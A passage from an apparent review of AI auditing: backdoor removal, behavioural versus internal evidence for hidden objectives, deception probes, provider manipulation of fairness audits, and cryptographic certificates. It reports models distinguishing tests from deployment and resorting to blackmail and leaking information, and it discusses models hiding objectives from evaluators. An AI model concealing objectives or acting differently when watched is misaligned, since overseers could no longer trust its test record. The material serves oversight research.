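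The theorem assumes that the auditor can read the weights, knows the training procedure and has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that one exists. The theorem could help an investigator who has collected several triggers after an incident, but it is of little use to an auditor who has never seen one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

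A user can be safe from a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

The starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random number *u*, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. The majority answer over many repetitions is therefore almost certainly right, even if no one knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

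For a model that predicts a score, the method works if the correct score is close to a linear function of the input fields. To score an input, the user picks two random points on a straight line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to the input. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so an alteration that affects few inputs rarely affects either point. The user repeats this and takes the median, which is nearly the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. The number of queries does not grow with the number of fields, and the user needs no labelled examples.

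The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the user can test with a random sample. The user must also assume that the correct scores are close to a linear function, or to a polynomial in another version, and that the inputs are spread uniformly over a known convex region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a method for yes-or-no inputs that produces a whole clean model. This method requires the true labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees.

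Extrapolation also magnifies errors. To guarantee a score within δ of the reference value, the basic linear method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of fields. For a claim with 20 fields and a tolerance of one point, the model's scores would have to be accurate to within 0.0025 points. Insurance claims are also not uniform over a convex region, and nobody has shown that a language model's answers have the required structure. The results show that removal without detection is possible in principle, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call them preliminary. Where the method applies, it protects users only if their queries pass through it.

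### Claims of absence

"This model has no hidden objective" is harder to test than a claim about decisions, because it concerns the reasons for the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu's argument that behaviour cannot establish such claims has four steps:

1. The claim concerns a property inside the model, which need not show in its outputs during a test.
2. A model that has the property but hides it under test can produce the same test record as a model without it.
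3. Behavioural evidence consists only of the test record.
4. A record that would be the same either way cannot establish that the property is absent.

If a model can hide an objective perfectly, no test record can prove that the objective is absent. The argument does not rule out probabilistic evidence, however, because its second step establishes only that perfect concealment is possible. How much a clean test record should reassure an auditor depends on how likely such concealment is.

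Let *q* be the probability that a model with a hidden objective produces a clean record, and assume that a model without one always does. A clean record then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by *q*. Suppose an auditor initially puts the probability of a hidden objective at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If every model with a hidden objective conceals it perfectly, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If each of 20 independent tests has a 20% chance of exposing the objective, *q* is 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%, and a clean record lowers the probability to 0.13%.

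If half of the models with hidden objectives conceal them perfectly and the other half have the same 20% chance of being caught in each test, *q* cannot fall below one half, and the probability cannot fall below 5.3%, however many tests the auditor adds. More behavioural testing is useful until the perfect concealers account for most of the remaining risk. The disagreement is therefore largely an empirical one about how common perfect concealers are.

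Seth and Sankarapu cite *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which reported that language models distinguished test settings from deployment, a reason to expect some concealment. But in the same experiments, models whose goals conflicted with their situation resorted to blackmail and leaked information, so behavioural tests do reveal some dangerous tendencies. Seth and Sankarapu also write that they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models, a condition that makes sense only if behaviour can count as evidence.

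They also respond to a comparison with aviation, where regulators accept probabilistic safety cases. Engineers understand comparatively well how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can encounter. Neither is true of the most capable AI models. An aircraft engineer can often estimate *q* in the calculation above for a known kind of fault, but an auditor of language models has no comparable record of natural hidden objectives from which to estimate it.

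Proponents of "AI control" avoid having to determine whether a model has a harmful objective by designing deployment rules that limit the damage if it does. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a complement but point out that it supports a different claim, namely that the risk is bounded as long as the operator follows the rules, whereas some laws concern the model itself.

### What 21 governance instruments presuppose

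To find out how often rules depend on claims that behaviour cannot establish, Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 governance instruments. Seventeen are national or international instruments from after 2019, and the other four serve as comparisons. For the access that verifiers can reach, Seth and Sankarapu took what outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Their inventory contains these ratings:

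| Rating | Meaning | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green/amber | Evaluators can check some of the claims now | 1 (Singapore's AI Verify) |
| Amber | Supervised access under contract could close the gap | 16 |
| Red | Closing the gap needs access that evaluators do not have at scale | 3 (the EU AI Act's Articles 14, 16 and 43, California's SB-53 and its vetoed predecessor SB-1047) |
| None | – | 1 (a UN General Assembly resolution) |

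Article 14 of the AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. Under a permissive reading, a provider could comply by supplying a picture that highlights influential words, even if the picture does not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion also mentions four red rows instead of the inventory's three, apparently because it counts SB-1047 twice. More seriously, eight of the amber rows list only behavioural access, which evaluators already have. By their definition, these rows have no gap and should be green.

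They also tested the overall finding by changing the ratings of the five most debatable amber rows, and still no instrument had adequate access for all its claims. But this result follows largely from their premise that claims of absence require evidence from inside the model. The inventory therefore shows how widely the problem would extend if that premise is right, but it is not separate evidence for the premise.

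### Evidence from inside the model

Casper and colleagues favour white-box access partly because it lets auditors search for failures more effectively and study the computation behind an answer. The cryptographic results show that this approach cannot work for every model. Experiments are needed to find out whether it works for the models that companies actually train.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind auditing game in which teams had to uncover a language model's hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with tools for studying the model's internals did materially better than a team without access to the data. This supports deeper access in general, but it does not isolate the value of the weights, because the weaker team also lacked the data. Training data alone can point to an objective, and an auditor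 can read it without access to the weights. The model was also certain to have a hidden objective, so the game measured how well auditors find one but not how often they raise false alarms about models without one.

Linear probes provide more specific evidence. A probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict, for instance, whether a response is deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on scenarios in which a model conceals something. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes reached AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest responses, the probes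 caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

Most of a deception probe's alarms can be false if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. Among a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if people or further tests can examine each alarm, but an alarm alone would not justify withdrawing a model.

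A probe can also reveal what the output does not. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin and colleagues, 2025) used probes on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The internal signal of a coming refusal dropped sharply during the reasoning. An auditor who reads only the final answer can see that the model complied, but not where the tendency to refuse disappeared.

Other ways of reading activations have been less reliable. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that try to separate these features without labelled examples, which would suit an auditor who does not know what to look for. But in several studies from 2025 and 2026 that Seth and Sankarapu review, they did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, or no better than random baselines. Another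 study also found negative results when it used automatically labelled features to detect deception. Linear probes, however, need labelled examples, and an auditor has none for a hidden objective of an unknown kind.

Seth and Sankarapu think the most serious objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence. A probe may detect a pattern that accompanies a property without causing the behaviour, and a provider may train a model to satisfy the check. They therefore want three kinds of evidence to agree. The provider would supply a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95, replace selected activations to show that they affect the behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three analyses within a fixed computing budget and publish the results even if the analyses failed.

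The proposed trial covers claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where the verifier can tell on held-out cases whether the model did X. Their example is refusing requests for help with biological weapons. "The model has no hidden objective" does not have this form, so even a successful trial would not settle the kind of claim their argument began with. They think probes and smaller-scale activation experiments are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full programme is not yet feasible on the largest models.

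Access to the weights can still reduce the uncertainty that behavioural tests leave. In the example with perfect concealers, behavioural tests could not lower the probability of a hidden objective below 5.3%. Suppose an internal check detects 90% of the concealers and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. If a model passes both the behavioural tests and this check, the probability drops to about 0.6%. If the check detects only 10% of the concealers, the probability stays near 5%. Auditors can measure the detection rate on models with planted objectives, as in the auditing game, but they then have to assume that objectives arising by accident in training leave similar traces.

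## Does the provider give the auditor the same answers as its users?

The bounds on error rates in an audit assume that the provider answers every query truthfully. A provider that knows about the audit may have a reason not to. Providers usually do know, because regulators generally have to notify a platform in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The audit then resembles a game in which the auditor chooses the queries, the provider chooses the answers, and the auditor never sees what users get.

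Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation from the end of 2025, based on internal Meta documents. Japanese regulators had been searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, to judge how well the company was dealing with scam ads. According to the documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, a week of searching turned up fewer than 100 such ads, with none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then added the practice to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

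Meta rejects the accusation. Blaze Media's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation* quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who argued that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. This is true of the deleted ads, since Meta removed them from Facebook and Instagram as well. But the regulators used their searches as a sample of all ads. Once Meta had deleted the scam ads that those searches found, the results no longer showed how common scam ads were elsewhere.

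A provider could therefore deceive an auditor by giving it answers that users don't get, or by giving everyone the same answers on the audited inputs and behaving differently on the rest, as Meta allegedly did.

### How few altered answers change a verdict

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a provider has to alter to pass a fairness audit. Let *S* be the audit set, with n₁ claims from women and n₀ from men, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of these claims that the model approves. The demographic parity gap on *S* is

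d_S = p₁ − p₀,

and the model passes if |d_S| ≤ ε. Suppose that the truthful answers have a gap d_true beyond this limit. Altering one answer about a woman changes p₁ by 1/n₁, and altering one about a man changes p₀ by 1/n₀. No single alteration can change the gap by more than 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. The number *m* of altered answers is therefore at least

m ≥ (|d_true| − ε) · n_min, rounded up.

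With 400 queries, half of them about women, n_min is 200. If the gap is 6 points and the limit is 5, the provider has to hide a disparity of 1 point, or 0.01, which takes 0.01 · 200 = 2 altered answers. At 6 points, the model approves 12 more claims in one group than in the other, and two alterations reduce that difference to 10 out of 200, or 5 points. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from women, one altered answer could be enough.

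An audit with 400 queries is too small to distinguish a gap of 6 points from one of 5, because its margin of error is about 9 points when approval rates are about 70%. To reduce the margin to one point, the auditor would need about 32,000 queries, and the provider would then have to alter about 160 answers to hide one point. That is still only 0.5% of the answers, the same share as 2 out of 400, and this share determines how likely a spot check is to find an altered answer.

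### Canaries

One kind of spot check uses canaries, audit queries whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. If the provider alters *m* of *n* answers, it alters any given canary with probability m/n, provided it cannot tell the canary from other queries. Let *q* be the probability that it cannot. Each canary then exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and all *k* canaries miss with probability (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, so

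Pr[detection] = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

If 2 of 400 answers are altered and q = 0.8, qm/n is 0.004. Five canaries then give a 2% chance of detecting the manipulation, and 50 give an 18% chance. A 95% chance would require 748 canaries, which is more than the number of queries in the audit.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest that the auditor can obtain the known answers from crowdworkers or through the provider's public interface. Crowdworkers can identify the correct answers, but an honest model sometimes gives wrong ones. On one of the datasets in the paper's experiments, the models were right only about two thirds of the time, so about a third of the honest answers would contradict a correct label. The formula doesn't account for these false alarms, so it requires the answers that the model gives to users, which the auditor can get by posing as an ordinary customer. The model must also give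 the same answer each time, which a language model with random sampling may not do.

Canaries would not have helped the regulators in Japan. Meta deleted the ads for everyone, so comparing the regulators' search results with those of ordinary users would have shown no difference. The regulators would have needed to run searches that Meta could not predict.

### Hiding the audit set

In an oblivious audit, the provider does not learn which answers the auditor reads. The protocol of Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues has four steps:

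1. The company and the auditor agree on a candidate set *C* of *N* claims, which is larger than the audit set.
2. The company runs its model on all of *C*, puts the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest, a cryptographic value that fixes the table's contents.
3. The auditor draws *n* claims at random from *C* and retrieves the answers to them by private information retrieval (PIR).
4. The auditor computes the gap d_S on these *n* claims, and the model passes if |d_S| ≤ ε.

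Private information retrieval (PIR) lets someone read a database entry without revealing which one. Suppose the answers form a matrix and the auditor wants the third column. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere gives that column. Before sending the vector, the auditor encrypts each number in it with a method that lets the company add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. The company can then compute the product, but it cannot decrypt the vector or the result. It also cannot tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, so it does not learn which column the auditor chose. The digest prevents the company from changing the matrix between queries.

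One retrieval from a 128 KiB table, more than enough for the largest candidate set in the experiments, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. At that rate, the auditor could read 18,000 answers in 20 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the table. Running a neural network on encrypted claims would also hide the queries, but every layer would require encrypted calculations.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues state that the auditor also learns nothing about the answers outside *S*, but PIR as they define it only hides the query from the company. To protect the rest of its table, the company would need a guarantee called symmetric PIR.

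To measure the benefit, they trained models on three datasets. The models predict whether a credit card customer will default, whether a criminal defendant will reoffend (the COMPAS data), and whether a tweet is hateful (HateDay). In each case they set the limit ε at half the model's gap, so that the provider had to hide the other half. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set. With 50 canaries, they obtained these detection rates:

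| Data | Groups differ by | Gap (points) | Share of smaller group | Provider knows the audit set | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS | gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards | gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards | age | 2.7 | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards | education | 4.4 | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards | marriage | 0.9 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
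| HateDay | language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is weakest on the HateDay data, where hiding the audit set raises the chance of detection but leaves it below 3%. The small gap only partly explains this. The models for married and unmarried credit card customers had almost the same gap, but those groups were nearly equal in size, and detection was about five times as likely. In a very unbalanced population, a few altered answers in the smaller group change its approval rate considerably, and a random canary seldom hits one of them.

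### How much does hiding the audit set add?

The detection rates for the oblivious audit depend on a theorem about how far a provider has to reduce its gap on the candidate set. The provider does not know which claims the auditor will draw, so a gap of exactly ε on *C* could come out above or below the limit on *S*. If the provider accepts a probability δ of failing, a gap on *C* of at most

ε − γ, where γ = √( 2 ln(4/δ) / n_min ),

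is small enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, each group's approval rate on *S* is then within γ/2 of its rate on *C* with sufficient probability. It follows that the provider can pass by altering (|d_C| − ε + γ) · N_min answers, where d_C is its true gap on *C* and N_min is the size of the smaller group in *C*.

This number of alterations is sufficient. The theorem does not show that a provider making fewer would fail, although Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the effort. The difference matters because detection depends on the share of answers altered. A candidate set ten times as large requires ten times as many alterations, but a canary is no more likely to hit one. The increase in detection therefore comes entirely from γ, the amount by which the provider over-corrects.

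In all seven experiments, γ is larger than the limit ε. For COMPAS and race, γ is 11.3 points and ε is 8.2, so the provider would need a gap below zero, which is impossible. In such cases, the published detection rates assume that the provider removes its entire gap. The provider had to hide only half of the gap, so this assumption doubles the share of altered answers and therefore roughly doubles the detection rates for small gaps.

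Ordinary sampling error implies a much smaller over-correction. In the COMPAS audit, the groups in the audit set have 473 and 916 members, and the auditor draws half of all candidates. The standard error of the gap is then at most 2.0 points. To pass with 80% probability, the target in the experiments, the provider has to keep the gap about 1.7 points below the limit.

| Over-correction | Altered answers among 2,778 candidates | Detection with 50 canaries |
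|---|---|---|
| None (the provider passes about half the time) | 78 | 68% |
| 1.7 points, from ordinary sampling error | 94 | 75% |
| 6.8 points, from a tighter bound in the paper's appendix | 143 | 88% |
| 8.2 points, which removes the whole gap (published result) | 156 | 90% |

Hiding the audit set raises detection from 68% to about 75% in this example, unless the provider over-corrects out of caution. A larger audit set would reduce the benefit further, because the provider would have less sampling error to guard against.

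The protocol has another advantage, which canaries do not measure. If a company really improves its service, but only on the inputs it expects the auditor to examine, it has to improve it on all of *C*. Most users benefit if *C* is large and representative.

The protocol does not show whether the answers in the table came from the model that users get. The digest fixes the answers but not the program that produced them, so the company could fill the table with the output of a model it never deploys. Canaries from the public interface can reveal this only on the few inputs they cover. For other inputs, the auditor would need a proof that ties each answer to a committed model, and users would need a test for substituted models.

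### Knowing the model class

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that changes its model after the audit. The new model has to agree with the old one on the audited inputs, because the auditor could repeat those queries. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays accurate for any such model the company switches to.

Random sampling does not guarantee that the approval rate an auditor measures will hold after the audit. Suppose the company has 2,000 claims from women and the auditor reads the answers to a random 1,000. The sample gives an accurate estimate of the women's approval rate during the audit. But if the company can choose any model, it can later keep its answers to the audited claims and approve or deny all of the other 1,000, so the overall rate could end up anywhere in a range 50 points wide.

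The auditor can do better if it knows what class of model the company uses. Each answer then rules out every model in the class that would have answered differently. Let *V* be the set of models that remain. Once the largest and smallest gaps among them differ by at most 2α, the auditor can report the midpoint, which is within α of the gap of every model in *V*. To get there with as few queries as possible, Yan and Zhang define the cost of *V* as 0 if the auditor can stop, and otherwise as

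Cost(V) = 1 + min_x max_y Cost(V[x, y]),

where V[x, y] contains the models in *V* that answer *y* to the query *x*. The auditor always chooses the query that leaves the least work after the least favourable answer. No deterministic method has a better worst case.

If the insurer's model approves every claim below some amount, the auditor can find this cut-off by repeated halving. After seven queries, the cut-offs that are still possible differ on fewer than 1% of claims. If half the claims come from women, the auditor knows the gap in approval rates between women and men to within a percentage point, and the insurer cannot change that gap much without contradicting an earlier answer. A random sample would need tens of thousands of queries for the same precision and would not protect against later changes.

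The optimal method is impractical for most model classes, because Yan and Zhang proved that the number of queries it needs is hard even to approximate. They also give a faster randomized method, but it requires the auditor to train many models of the same class, and their experiments covered only linear models on small datasets. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses their program as a baseline, except on data with more than two groups, because the program assumes exactly two.

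Knowing the class is no help if it contains models for every possible pattern of answers. For this case, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that the largest and smallest gaps consistent with an audit differ by

2 − (audited share of the women's claims + audited share of the men's claims).

After an audit of 10% of each group, the difference is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. The formula depends only on the number of audited claims in each group, so no method of choosing queries can beat random sampling. The same applies to an auditor who doesn't know the model class.

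Real model classes are not quite this flexible, so Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues also tested four common types of model with 500 settings. They measured each class's capacity by how well its models could fit random labels. The range of gaps consistent with a random audit grew with capacity and came close to 2 on two of the three datasets. Simple linear models had a very narrow range on the larger datasets, so regulators have some reason to prefer simple models where they are accurate enough.

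Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap in approval rates between two groups could still grow after an audit with *B* queries. Let *w* be the number of answers that would widen the gap if changed, namely denials in the favoured group and approvals in the other. Even if every query checks one of these answers, the gap could still grow by at least (w − B)/s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose the insurer handles 5,000 claims from men and approves 70%, and 5,000 from women and approves 67%. Then *w* is 1,500 + 3,350 = 4,850, and after 1,000 such queries the gap could still grow by (4,850 − 1,000)/5,000, or 77 percentage points.

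A company that fully used this freedom would deny nearly every woman whose claim the auditor had not examined, and its customers would notice. The formula describes what the audit record rules out, but it poorly predicts what a company would do. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues consistently found less room for change than the formula gives, because neither type of model can produce every pattern of answers. Larger audits reduced this room but did not eliminate it.

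### Knowing the right answers

The auditor may know more about the task than about the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the auditor has a set of correctly labeled cases and considers a model plausible if its error rate on them stays below a threshold. The auditor then checks whether the provider's answers are both fair and plausible. If they are fair but contain too many errors, the auditor has reason to suspect that the provider altered them.

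The labelled cases have to be secret. If the provider knows which models the auditor considers plausible, it can choose answers that pass both checks, so a public benchmark gives no protection against this kind of deception. Canaries also have to be secret, because if the provider can identify all of them, *q* is zero and so is the detection rate.

Even secret labels help the auditor only if fairness and accuracy conflict. If the correct labels have no gap between the groups, a provider can report fair answers without contradicting them, and the auditor cannot detect the alterations. Detection becomes more likely as the gap in the labels grows relative to the tolerated error. To calculate the exact probability, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that all plausible models are equally likely, because the auditor does not know which ones companies tend to train.

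Their experiments do not depend on this assumption. They used US census data to predict whether a person has a job, and photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person is smiling. Depending on the task and the model, a provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. They also varied the audit size from 100 to 5,000 queries, with the tolerated error fixed at the error rate of the best model they had trained. As the audit grew, the gap that a provider could hide fell to zero only for the smiling task. Smiles are easy to recognize, so honest models all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict threshold.

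The insurer's audit has the same weakness. The model errs on 400 of 10,000 claims, and the auditor tolerates 500 errors, so the insurer could give 100 more wrong answers and still pass the accuracy check. If half the claims come from women, those 100 answers could hide 2 points of the demographic parity gap.

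## What does a cryptographic certificate prove?

An insurer that can choose its answers freely can pass a fairness audit by altering a few of them. Cryptography can remove that freedom. The insurer fixes its model at the start and then proves that the audit results come from that model, without showing it to the auditor. This produces a certificate, which anyone with the required information can check, showing that a precisely stated property holds under listed assumptions. Its value to a policyholder depends on the property, and Luck and colleagues found that several earlier schemes certify a narrower property than auditors want.

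### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The insurer takes its model *h*, draws a long random string ρ, and computes

com = Commit(h; ρ).

The insurer sends the commitment com to the auditor and keeps the model *h* and the random string ρ. The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash of the model's weights and ρ. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. The commitment is therefore binding, meaning the insurer cannot later present a different model that matches com. It is also hiding, meaning com reveals nothing about *h*. Hiding requires ρ, because without it a competitor who suspected that the insurer used a certain public model could hash that model and compare the result with com.

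A zero-knowledge proof lets the insurer convince the auditor that a statement about the hidden model is true, without the auditor learning anything else. Like the interactive proofs for error rates, such a proof system is complete, but it has a stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness. This means that a prover who convinces the auditor must know secret data that make the statement true, except with a very small probability.

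The insurer has to prove that it knows a suitable model behind com. A proof that such a model merely exists would be worthless, because a hash is far shorter than a model. A huge number of combinations of models and random strings therefore produce the same value of com, and some of those models almost certainly pass any fairness test. Cryptographers define this knowledge with an extractor, an algorithm that can compute the secret data from any prover that convinces the auditor. Since the commitment is binding, the insurer can know only one model that matches com.

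*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes how to turn a computation into a statement that can be proved. Software first rewrites the computation as a circuit *C* of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime *p*. The prover then shows that it knows a secret *w* with C(x, w) = y, where *x* and *y* are public. The weighted sums in a neural network fit this circuit form once the insurer has rounded the weights to whole multiples of a small unit. A ReLU does not, so the prover shows that each of its input-output pairs appears in a table of correct pairs.

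Many proof systems encode the intermediate values of the calculation in a polynomial. The prover commits to the polynomial, and the verifier asks for its values at a few random points. A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points. If *d* is a million and *p* has 128 bits, the probability that a single random check misses a difference is below 10⁻³². To keep the weights secret, the prover uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

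### What the proof leaves open

In the workflow that Luck and colleagues criticize, the auditor begins by sending the audit set *S*. The insurer then commits to its model and proves this statement:

"I know *h* and ρ such that com = Commit(h; ρ) and f(h, S) = 1."

Here *f* is the audited property, such as an error rate of at most 5% on *S*. The property can also cover training. The insurer then commits to its training data as well, and *f* holds only if *h* is the model that the stated training procedure produces from that data.

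Such a proof prevents the insurer from altering even one answer to hide an unfavourable decision, so the auditor needs no canaries and need not keep its choice of queries secret. The auditor can also sign com, and the insurer can later prove to each policyholder that her decision came from the model that com commits to.

But the statement concerns only the set *S*, so it does not imply F, the property a policyholder relies on, which concerns new claims from *D*. Hoeffding's inequality would connect the two properties if *S* were independent of *h*, but here the insurer saw *S* before it committed to *h*. Luck and colleagues showed that a model fitted to a known audit set can pass with over 99% accuracy and still be right on less than 30% of new cases from the same distribution.

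An additional proof of correct training does not close this gap, because the insurer chooses the training data. The cryptography has still worked, since the proven statement is true, which is all that soundness guarantees.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues' repair changes the order of the steps:

1. The insurer commits to its model *h* and sends com to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws *n* claims independently from *D*, with their correct decisions, and sends this set *S* to the insurer.
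3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that it knows an *h* and a ρ with com = Commit(h; ρ) and f(h, S) = 1.

The insurer can no longer adapt the model to *S*, so *S* is a random sample for the purpose of testing *h*. A sample still cannot distinguish a model whose error rate is exactly at the limit from one whose error rate is slightly above it. Luck and colleagues therefore introduce a somewhat weaker property, F̃. The protocol should accept nearly every model that has F and reject nearly every model that lacks even F̃. It may accept or reject a model that has F̃ but not F.

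Their definition of soundness uses F̃. Let p_acc be the probability that a possibly dishonest insurer gets the auditor to accept. The protocol is F̃-relaxed knowledge sound with error κ if an efficient extractor can, with probability at least p_acc − κ, obtain from that insurer either a model that matches com and has F̃, or two different models that both match com. Finding two such models would break the commitment, so in practice an insurer that passes must have a model with F̃.

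The main theorem requires two statistical bounds. For every model *h*, over the random draw of *S*,

Pr[ f(h, S) ≠ 1 ] ≤ p_fnr if F(h) = 1, and

Pr[ f(h, S) = 1 ] ≤ p_fpr if F̃(h) ≠ 1.

The first bound limits false negatives, good models that fail. The second limits false positives, bad models that pass. If both hold, and the commitment and the proof system are secure, then the protocol is binding and has these guarantees:

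- An insurer whose model has F passes, except with probability p_fnr.
- The protocol is F̃-relaxed knowledge sound with error κ + p_fpr, where κ is now the error of the proof system alone.
- The auditor learns nothing about *h* beyond the fact that it has F, provided that p_fnr is negligible.

Luck and colleagues prove the second guarantee by constructing the extractor. It first obtains a model *h* that matches com and passes on some set *S*. A dishonest insurer might know several models that match com and choose among them after seeing *S*, so the extractor draws fresh sets and repeats the extraction until it obtains a model *h′* that matches com and passes on a fresh set *S′*. If *h* and *h′* differ, the insurer has broken the commitment. If they are the same, the extractor had *h* before it drew *S′*, and a model without F̃ passes on a fresh set with probability at most p_fpr.

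The theorem separates the cryptography from the statistics, so a designer can choose any secure commitment and proof system and then only has to find an *f* that approximates F well on a sample.

### The guarantee for accuracy and fairness

For an accuracy audit with error limit *t* and a tolerance δ, the three properties are

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| F (wanted) | true error ≤ t |
| f (checked) | error on S ≤ t + δ |
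| F̃ (guaranteed) | true error ≤ t + 2δ |

A model with F fails the audit only if its error on *S* exceeds its true error by more than δ. A model without F̃ passes only if its error on *S* is more than δ below its true error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each event by 2 exp(−2nδ²). Except with that probability, the auditor therefore accepts only a model whose true error is at most t + 2δ, even if the insurer is dishonest.

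Luck and colleagues give two configurations that keep both rates below 0.001. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, nδ² is 10,000 · 0.0004 = 4, so the bound is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.00067. With n = 40,000 and δ = 0.01, nδ² and the bound are the same. The figures are correct but slightly conservative, because only one direction of sampling error matters in each case. The factor of 2 is therefore unnecessary, and removing it lowers the bound to about 0.00034.

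For the insurer, the tolerance has a considerable effect:

| Claims | δ | Models that almost always pass | Auditor accepts up to | Guaranteed true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | true error up to 5% | 7% on S | 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | true error up to 5% | 6% on S | 7% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | true error up to 3% | 4% on S | 5% |

If the law limits error to 5% and the auditor has to guarantee that a model complies, only the last row meets that requirement. A model with a true error of 4% complies with the law but passes the audit only about half the time. To be confident of getting a certificate, the company needs a model whose error is clearly below the legal limit, or it has to pay for a larger audit set.

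The 0.00067 is the probability that a bad model passes in a single attempt, not that a model which has passed is bad.

Demographic parity requires more data than accuracy. The auditor accepts a gap of up to t + 2δ on *S*, and the guarantee is that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. Both error rates are at most 4 exp(−2·n_min·δ²), where n_min is the size of the smaller group in *S*. If half of the 10,000 claims come from women and δ is 0.02, this bound is 7%, a hundred times the bound for accuracy, and the guaranteed gap is 8 points above *t*. To guarantee a gap of at most t + 4 points with an error probability of 0.001, the auditor would need about 41,500 claims from each group.

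The configurations for accuracy also do not meet one condition of the theorem. Full zero knowledge requires a negligible p_fnr, comparable to the chance of guessing a cryptographic key, and 0.00067 is far too large. To reach 2⁻¹²⁸ with δ = 0.02, the auditor would need about 112,000 claims. Luck and colleagues mention that one could relax the definition instead. The practical loss seems minor, since the auditor only learns, in rare cases, that a good model did badly on one sample.

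A greater practical burden is that the insurer learns the claims during the audit, so the auditor cannot reuse them for the next model. Luck and colleagues name three ways to deal with this. The auditor can collect fresh claims for each audit, audit continuously on real users' queries, or use secure multiparty computation, in which the insurer and the auditor calculate the result together without seeing each other's data. This last option could keep the audit set secret, but the protocol would need more computing resources.

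### Nine earlier schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that prepares for the audit data. For schemes that hide both the model and its training data, the main question was whether the provider has to commit before it sees the audit set.

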